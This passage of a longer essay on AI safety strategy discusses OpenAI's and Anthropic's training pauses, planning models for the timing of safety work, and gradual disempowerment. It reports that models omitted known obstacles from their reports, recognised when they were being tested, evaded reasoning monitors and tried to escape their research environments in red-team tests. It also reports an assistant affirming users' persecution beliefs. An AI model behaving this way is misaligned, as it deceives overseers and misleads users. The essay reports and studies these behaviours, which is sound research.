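OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause. The company turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable while the result is something the user would never have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, but the replay covered only failures the company already knew about.

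The second pause was broader, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its research systems from one another and from the internet, and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token (the unit of text a model produces) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If staff receive a highest-priority alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

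The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This is a much larger safety overhead than the 2 per cent or less that InstructGPT's training added, although that figure is for training a model rather than running it.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the July attack. It had not been monitoring every research run that used tools. A short pause suits this kind of problem well, because OpenAI already had a stopgap that would probably have worked and needed time to apply it everywhere.

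The September pause began 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter rules. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found no trivial route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors.

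Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, but outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

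Every pause led to better containment, monitoring or training, which is good evidence that a company can find and repair faults while AI is still weak enough to contain. But a new failure followed each of the first two repairs within months, and OpenAI used none of the pauses to work out what an AI should value or why its goals would last.

### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), this was because the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done.

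This is a clearer case of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a finished product while competing closely with Anthropic. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to the OpenAI safety report that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

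That result is awkward because poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared the successor with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so it may still report more honestly than GPT-6.1 did. But it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that a similar score therefore means OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible because a more capable model can do more harm, and its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if it can detect that it is being tested.

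### Waiting before the next generation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it. This was the company's main delay, and it did not follow an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that pretraining would start in January 2027 instead of November 2026, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and said Anthropic would wait longer if its safety progress was not good enough by January.

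Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from training and running models to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. The reassignments may matter more than the delay because they change what employees work on during it.

The real delay is shorter than the official one, because smaller-scale research continues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. As a rough guide:

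Real delay = length of pause × (1 − share of normal progress that continues)

If progress continues at a third of its normal rate during a six-week pause, the pause delays the next model by four weeks. But if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a four-week delay now holds back as much progress as an eight-week delay used to.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also kept releasing models through the autumn. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, since they would have nearly the same access as employees. In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators.

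Amodei also announced a trial rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. He wants a law requiring companies to wait about 60 to 90 days after a large increase in capability.

A rule like this limits how many generations of AI can help build the next one in a year:

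| Waiting period | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The table assumes that building each generation takes no time, so it shows the fastest takeoff the rule would allow. People would always have the waiting period to study a new model before it helped build another. But the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is than the last. Yudkowsky's counter of unreviewed improvements had the same weakness. Amodei's proposal partly deals with this by letting a regulator extend the wait. Companies might also get around the rule by making many improvements that are each too small to count, or by describing capability research as safety research.

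Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI developers agree on a common capability limit and not exceed it until they can monitor their models better (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a set of text. A lower value means better predictions. But companies train on different data, and later training can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

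By early December the ceiling was still a proposal. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse, but it would not address the danger that prompted OpenAI's three pauses, which all began with models in internal use or testing.

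### How much time would be enough

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans by how much political support they would need. Under Plan A, countries cooperate and gain about ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power inside a company. Under Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem.

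Greenblatt judged the risk of an AI takeover to be 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Plan A was much safer than the others, but after considering how likely each plan was, he thought most effort should go into Plans C and D. Plan C is a stopgap meant to produce a better one, because it aims to hand safety research over to AI systems quickly, using methods that may be rather crude.

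Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to improve alignment. He links his goal to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, without halting training or technical progress.

He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about experiments, but it doesn't apply to theory. MIRI's mathematicians did not need a capable language model to study whether an agent can trust its successor, and an extra year would have been as useful to them in 2023 as in 2026.

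In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI development anywhere. Governments would later use it to halt frontier AI development until researchers had good reason to think it could resume without a catastrophe. The team thought the necessary research might take decades.

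A simple calculation shows how much the length matters for the theory. Suppose researchers have a 10 per cent chance of completing it in ten years, and the chance of success is the same in each year. The chance of completing it in *t* years is then 1 − 0.9^(*t*/10):

| Plan | Time | Chance of completing the theory | Chance if research is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | 6 weeks | 0.1% | 1% |
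| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2–9 months | 0.2–0.8% | 2–8% |
| Amodei's slowdown | 1–2 years | 1–2% | 10–19% |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1–3 years | 1–3% | 10–27% |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | 10 years | 10% | 65% |
| MIRI's halt, if it lasted 30 years | 30 years | 27% | 96% |

The 10 per cent is an invented figure and may be too high, given MIRI's record. The last column shows what the plans would gain if AI systems did much of the research, though a tenfold increase may not be possible in work on specifying values. On these numbers, delays of a few months are useful only for stopgaps. A delay of a year or two could help with the theory if AI greatly speeds up the research. People working at their present speed would have a reasonable chance of finishing it only with the longest delays.

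Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also thought a year or two was too short, even with AI doing safety research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown of many years. If China were determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

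A long halt would give researchers time to work on theory but wouldn't ensure that they did. MIRI itself stopped sponsoring its theorists in 2024. A halt would also limit researchers to studying the AI systems that existed when it began, which may differ greatly from the ones they need to make safe.

### Rivals, lost benefits and catching up

The most obvious objection to a pause is that rivals will carry on. Amodei estimates, according to WPXI, that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for a year would therefore probably lose its lead and some of its influence over how others build AI. Winter and Bullock similarly object in *Radical Optionality* that strict national rules may drive development to countries with less oversight.

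This objection doesn't rule out a short pause, as the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show. A longer pause needs an agreement, which companies can't easily make alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult. Amodei pointed out that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

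Amodei also hopes to influence rivals by example. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which encourages everyone to go faster. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even the best company's safety standards are far too low.

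A delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the benefits lost by waiting have to be compared with the risk it removes. Suppose safe AI would bring 100 years of equal benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, going ahead now gives an average of 0.90 × 100 = 90 years of benefits. Waiting a year gives 0.91 × 99 = 90.1 if it lowers the risk to 9 per cent. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about one percentage point or more. This calculation treats everyone's benefits as interchangeable, and people who would die during that year could reasonably object.

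A third objection is that AI may catch up quickly once a pause ends, because better chips and new ideas accumulate during it. Suppose AI normally gains one unit of capability a month, but development stops for the first 12 months and AI then gains three units a month until it has caught up. An AI that would have reached a dangerous level of 15 units in month 15 now reaches it in month 17. The pause delays the danger by only two months, and people have five months instead of fifteen to watch AI approach it.

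They have still had a year to prepare, which helps a great deal if they can prepare without seeing the more capable models. The rush after the pause would most weaken stopgaps that depend on observing new failures. Governments could reduce this problem by controlling chips during the pause and letting capability rise in stages when it ends, but these measures are much harder to agree on and enforce than a pause at one company.

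### The US government's position

The US government has not supported a general slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That month he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The government also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither step requires anyone to delay a model, though both could help people verify a later agreement.

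Amodei's proposed law would let authorities block the training or release of a model that reached a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. A company couldn't rewrite that threshold the way it can rewrite its own. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, which might improve the chances of legislation. A bill would still need the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

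Winter and Bullock propose a compromise in which governments that don't yet want to restrict AI start collecting information from companies, protecting whistleblowers, developing their own tests and writing rules they can update quickly. This would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow AI. It wouldn't give researchers extra time until a government used its new powers, and a government that waited for clear evidence of danger might gain very little time.

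## Gradual loss of human influence in a slow takeoff

Even if every stopgap works on its own AI system, people could still lose their influence over the society that uses those systems. Nesov raised a similar possibility in 2013, arguing that AIs could come to threaten humanity without a sudden intelligence explosion. A slow takeoff makes this loss of influence more likely because it gives companies and governments years to put AI to work throughout society.

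### Goals that people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a catastrophe so slow that people might never agree it was happening. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure over a short period. For example, an AI can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for telling Bob whether Alice would help create the kind of society he values, because nobody can score the answer.

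Suppose a police force judges its AI by the number of reported crimes. At first the AI lowers the number by preventing crime. Later it lowers the number further by discouraging complaints and hiding police failures. People notice and choose a better measure, which works for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they give that job to AI as well and judge the results by another measure.

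Christiano expected similar problems in companies and legislatures. People would get richer for a time, so even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. He also described a sudden ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a war or disaster makes many of them fail together.

He called these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Intent alignment means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. The police wanted less crime, not fewer complaints, so the police AI fails in this sense, and better alignment would help.

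### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to preserve human influence. They argued that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to avoid a revolt. If AI replaces these people, institutions have less reason to serve them.

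A hypothetical country illustrates the effect on government finances. It taxes wages at 35 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent. Automation triples national income, but the share paid as wages falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Tax from wages | 21 | 5.25 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 57 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 72% | 8% |
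| Revenue lost if a strike halves wages for a year | 36% | 4% |
| Extra revenue from a training scheme that costs 1 and raises wages by 5% | 1.05 | 0.26 |

The government now has twice as much money and could spend it on its citizens. But training workers no longer pays for itself, and a general strike would cost the government little. Citizens depend on their votes and on officials' goodwill. If AI also does the work of the police and army, officials who ignore an election have less reason to fear the public.

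*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to states like Saudi Arabia and Oman, which depend mainly on oil. The comparison partly supports the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Every oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

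Automation may not make the government richer. In the main calculation in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises output by 12 per cent but moves income from wages to capital, which many countries tax less. If foreigners own all the added capital, much of the new income escapes tax and the pressure on public finances rises. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that a tax on robots would miss the most durable profits, which multinational companies can collect as AI licence fees and record abroad. A levy on AI revenue would reach those profits. Without one, citizens could lose their bargaining power while their government came to depend on a few foreign companies.

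Wages might not give an early warning either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, a technology that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. Workers could therefore be better off for years while their share of the economy, and the influence that comes with it, declined.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues thought changes in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. Companies that earn money from AI can lobby for laws that favour more automation. AI systems can produce most of what people read and watch, including persuasive arguments for giving AI more control. A government that needs its citizens less has less reason to resist either trend. They concluded that the loss of human influence would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction, because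 keeping people alive and well takes substantial resources.

Competition can drive this process even if every AI obeys its owner. Suppose half of all capital belongs to people who check their AI's important decisions, and it grows by 10 per cent a year. The other half belongs to people who leave everything to AI, and it grows by 15 per cent. After 30 years the careful owners have 21 per cent of the total, and after 50 years they have 10 per cent. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that a personal AI perfectly aligned with its owner does not remove the pressure to compete. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment to a given user and developer.

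### Whether owners would keep control

In the rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic disputed the paper's economic argument, and several of its authors replied. The critic argued that if AIs own nothing, the income they produce goes to the people who own them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus. The critic agreed that a few people might end up with nearly all the wealth and power, and considered this the danger, but saw little reason why those few would lose it too.

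Kulveit replied that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. People who lose their savings today can still work, but people who relied entirely on their savings would have nothing left to live on.

Another reader pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. Kulveit's example shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without noticing.

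The critic argued that careful owners could grow as fast as their competitors by also leaving their AI to make money unsupervised, and deciding later how to spend it. This works only if they can trust the AI unsupervised for decades. A full theory is meant to justify that trust and stopgaps are not, so careful owners who have only stopgaps must choose between supervising their AI and keeping up with their rivals.

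### Good advice and reasons to ignore it

Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders that they were losing control and help them agree to stop. The critic noted that only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree. The critic guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite alignment being solved was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The argument behind this guess is strong, since people who control a powerful AI have a strong reason to ask it whether they are about to lose that control.

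The paper gives several reasons why leaders might not act on the answer. Leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Some might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Even leaders who want to cooperate may not agree on how to divide the benefits.

The authors also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the institution, officials may come to approve decisions they no longer influence. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. The critic asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first problem and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. The answer depends on who writes and can change those goals, which is both a constitutional and a technical question.

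The critic also doubted that AI would stay in the state this scenario requires, aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to represent people. The critic's reason was that developers could set millions of AIs to work on improving alignment. That would help if companies wanted better-aligned AI, but the critic conceded that they might find flattering AI more profitable than truthful AI. People would also have to recognise when AI seemed well aligned but still fell short.

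### Resistance and the time to respond

Because the process is gradual, the critic thought people could wait until the problems appeared, when they would understand them better and have more capable AI to help. This usual argument for stopgaps in a slow takeoff is less convincing here, because the process weakens people's ability to correct mistakes. Although someone who finds a fault in a chatbot can still retrain it, citizens who discover that their government no longer responds to them may already have lost the power to change that.

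Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people who interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects results to differ between countries. The European Union's worker protections could soften the shock, and China's Communist Party could control how companies deploy AI.

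These are good reasons to doubt that every country would drift in the same direction. But Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. A strike works because an employer still needs the strikers. In the invented country, organised workers have far more influence before automation than after it, so resistance could prevent the outcome if it comes early.

### What researchers have measured

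*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of how real conversations with an AI assistant might disempower people. Using automated tools that protected users' privacy, the researchers rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the risk that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and sometimes wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some of the users who seemed to send these messages later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

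The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At one in 1,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such conversations daily. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the kind of people who gave ratings may have changed.

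Users also gave these conversations more approval than average. This supports one part of the scenario, because a company that trains AI on users' approval may be rewarding it for making users' decisions for them. The finding is only indirect evidence about institutions, since Sharma and colleagues studied single chats and mostly measured potential rather than actual harm. People can also hand over decisions willingly and benefit from doing so.

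It is much harder to test whether AI has made any government less responsive to its citizens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without one, they can't easily distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces human influence, or say how much displacement is too much. The case for the scenario therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

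### What a full theory would prevent

Kulveit replied to the critic by distinguishing two meanings of alignment. He thought people could still lose their influence to AIs that do what their developer wants and handle conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agreed that people would keep their influence if AIs carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is close to Yudkowsky's original aim for Friendly AI. A full theory of Friendly AI could therefore prevent the loss.

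A full theory of Friendly AI would prevent a gradual loss of human influence only if the most powerful systems followed it, either because the first such system was Friendly or because developers were required to make theirs Friendly. A company might know how to build an AI that serves everyone and still choose to build one that serves its shareholders. If the Friendly version costs more or grows more slowly, competitors could overtake it.

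An unfinished theory of Friendly AI could make the loss of human influence worse. If researchers learn how to keep an AI's goals stable but not how to specify humanity's values, the owners of the first powerful AI could give it their own goals and keep those goals in place indefinitely. This would keep the owners in control and make the loss of influence permanent for everyone else.

A slow takeoff therefore requires political and economic measures even if the technical work goes well, because companies will probably deploy many AIs before anyone finishes the theory. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work would lie in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can meet their basic needs.

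A tax on AI would give governments money to support people but no new reason to do so. The critic suggested using such a tax to give everyone capital, which they would be legally required to keep invested, spending only the returns. A $500,000 account earning 4 per cent would pay $20,000 a year. A government could then cut people's incomes only by taking their property, which is harder than letting a benefit lapse. But as Kulveit points out, property rights depend on the state, so people would also need courts and elections that officials can't ignore, and human control over the police and army.

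The critic's advice to wait is more reasonable for research than for these laws. *Position* urges governments to pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. In the invented country, a strike for such a law would cost the government 36 per cent of its revenue before automation and 4 per cent afterwards. Slowing AI development would give citizens more time to use their influence.

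## Models for dividing effort between stopgaps and theory

Fox and Sotala wanted people to pursue stopgaps and the theory at the same time but didn't say how much effort each should get. They gave each project a fixed chance of success in their figures, but in practice the chance depends on how many people work on a project and whether they finish before dangerous AI arrives. Several researchers have since built models that include both factors.

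### Work that gains from waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work does most to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The main reason he gave to wait was the nearsightedness described earlier. He thought that specific research could easily have less than a tenth of the value if done now rather than later. The early work might address the wrong risk, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might make it much easier.

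He also gave four reasons to start some work early:

- *Course setting.* If people are preparing for the wrong problem, changing direction early saves more wasted work.
- *Self-improvement.* A researcher who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- *Growth.* An early hour spent persuading others to help might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth.* Some projects consist of stages that people must finish in order, as builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next.

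Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on the first three and do most of the specific research afterwards. The median expert estimate at the time gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, so he thought most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away.

Nearsightedness is a bigger problem for stopgaps than for the theory, because stopgaps usually depend on how a particular kind of AI works, while the theory is meant to cover every design. The theory probably also has more serial depth. Ord's reasoning therefore favours starting the theory first and building stopgaps later, if there is time for both. He was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of at most a couple of years.

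The case for postponing stopgaps has also weakened since 2014, because researchers can now test them on AI systems much more like the ones they worry about.

### Preparing for early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, added uncertainty about when AI will arrive. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compared work that helps if human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work that helps if it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Many people will have time to prepare for a late arrival, but only people working now can prepare for an early one, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total effort to prepare for it.

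The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years of work, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. One extra year adds about 0.14 points if the total is 100, but only 0.014 if the total is 1,000. The value of an extra year is therefore inversely proportional to the total work that people will do.

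Cotton-Barratt's first model compares the two kinds of work by multiplying three ratios:

Value of early-case work / value of late-case work = (chance of early arrival / chance of late arrival) × (relevance of today's early-case work / relevance of today's late-case work) × (total late-case work / total early-case work)

He asked colleagues for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra hour spent preparing for early arrival was worth about three times as much as one spent preparing for late arrival, although late arrival was four to five times as likely.

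The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase today is still a 1 per cent increase when AI arrives. A comparison of how much work each case has already received therefore replaces the second and third ratios. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes late-case work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-case work.

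Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and drew only a weak conclusion, that people should prepare more for early arrival. His colleagues' estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for every ratio and 153 with the highest.

In these models, "early" meant before about 2035. If the other medians stay the same, the second model also favours early-case work once the chance of early arrival exceeds 25 per cent.

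Cotton-Barratt connected the choice between preparing for AI to arrive early or late with the choice between stopgaps and theory, though the two are not quite the same. He suggested that people preparing for early arrival might assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that kind, while more time might favour a comprehensive approach.

### An illustration with two projects

An invented example shows how diminishing returns affect the division of effort. AI arrives early or late with equal probability. Only stopgaps can help in the early case, and only the theory can help in the late case. If stopgaps receive a share *s* of the effort, they succeed in the early case with probability 0.4√*s*, and the theory succeeds in the late case with probability 0.6√(1 − *s*). The overall chance of success is:

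0.5 × 0.4√*s* + 0.5 × 0.6√(1 − *s*)

This is highest when *s* is 4/13, or about 31 per cent. The last column of the table uses proportional returns instead of square roots, so half the effort gives half the maximum chance.

| Share of effort for stopgaps | Chance of success, diminishing returns | Chance of success, proportional returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
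| 50% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With diminishing returns, moving the first 1 per cent of effort from theory to stopgaps adds 2 percentage points in one case and subtracts 0.15 in the other. If returns are proportional to effort, an hour of work on theory is always worth more than an hour on stopgaps, so all the effort should go to theory.

An equal split is almost as good as the best one here, so people don't need to find the exact optimum. The chance of early arrival matters much more. If that chance is 25 per cent, the best share for stopgaps falls to 5 per cent, and if it is 75 per cent, the best share rises to 80 per cent.

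The square root may overstate what partial effort on the theory achieves, because an unfinished theory may be of little use. If the theory's chance of success instead rises with the square of its share of effort, the best share for stopgaps is about 3 per cent. The share is this small because, although this assumption makes the theory harder to complete, it also means that taking effort away from the theory lowers its chance of success more. But if the theory is unlikely enough to succeed even with everyone working on it, all the effort should go to stopgaps.

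The example also assumes that a successful stopgap solves the early case permanently. If it instead holds only until people finish the theory, and their chance of finishing is the same as in the late case, the best share of effort for stopgaps is about 10 per cent, which gives an overall chance of 0.32.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model of a single funder who spends money on research and on influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. As spending grows, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then with diminishing returns.

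With their inputs, the funder should usually spend 5 to 35 per cent of its money each year. They estimated that AI safety funders were spending 3 per cent or less. The best rate was highest for a hard problem with AI expected around 2030, and only about 5 or 6 per cent for an equally hard problem with AI expected around 2050.

Cook and Corlouer also tested the argument for theory that a funder who expects AI soon, but considers that case hopeless, should save money for the less likely case in which AI comes late. In their model, this was the best strategy only occasionally, when success was unlikely at first but became much more likely after a few decades of preparation, and other conditions also held.

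### Work that has to be done in sequence

In all these models, people can make up for lost time by adding staff or money. Nate Soares argues in a 2022 post, *A note about differential technological development*, that this is impossible for part of alignment research. Differential technological development is the idea that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up ones that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

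Soares imagined that alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten a chain. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If research completes all 900 parallel years but brings AGI two years closer, the project fails because only 24 years are left for the 25-year chains.

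Soares thought studying the behaviour of existing AI systems was mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for a theory was mostly sequential. He pointed out that some sciences did not replace their basic concepts until a new generation of scientists arrived. On this view, a stopgap that speeds up AI development leaves less time to finish the theory, and more funding cannot make up for the lost years. Even so, he did not want everyone to work on theory, because he was too pessimistic about its chances.

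His conclusion is less stark if the date is uncertain. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years. The 25-year chains then have a 50 per cent chance of being finished in time, or 46 per cent if AGI comes two years sooner. If the parallel work would otherwise have had only an even chance of being finished, completing it in exchange for those two years raises the chance that both are finished in time from 25 to 46 per cent. If other people would have finished it anyway, the same trade lowers that chance from 50 to 46 per cent. Soares thought the sequential work was the bottleneck, which is closer to the second case.

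A commenter objected that the argument applies only if success requires a comprehensive theory. In a slow takeoff, a practical "craft" of alignment might be enough to align human-level AI, which could then help improve the craft before anyone builds something more capable. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity" and thought it would probably require developers to agree not to build AI more powerful than they knew how to align.

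Another commenter doubted that people can tell in advance which work is sequential. People may not know which theoretical question matters until parallel experiments have narrowed the possibilities. This is a good reason not to neglect experiments, but it doesn't shorten a 25-year sequence of work.

AI researchers as fast as those in Shulman's calculation could finish the serial work sooner, if they were able to do it. Extra copies of the AI would help only with the parallel work.

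Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that even parallel work needs ways of dividing tasks, coordinating researchers and combining their results. Whichever is scarcer, research effort or these methods, limits progress. Many AIs of ordinary speed would therefore tend to help stopgaps more than theory, and poor coordination would reduce that benefit.

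### When stopgaps bring AI sooner

To include this side effect in the invented example, suppose that the chance of early arrival rises from 50 per cent in proportion to the share of effort moved to stopgaps.

| Chance of early arrival if all effort goes to stopgaps | Best share for stopgaps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no side effect) | 31% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 25% | 0.34 |
| 80% | 18% | 0.34 |

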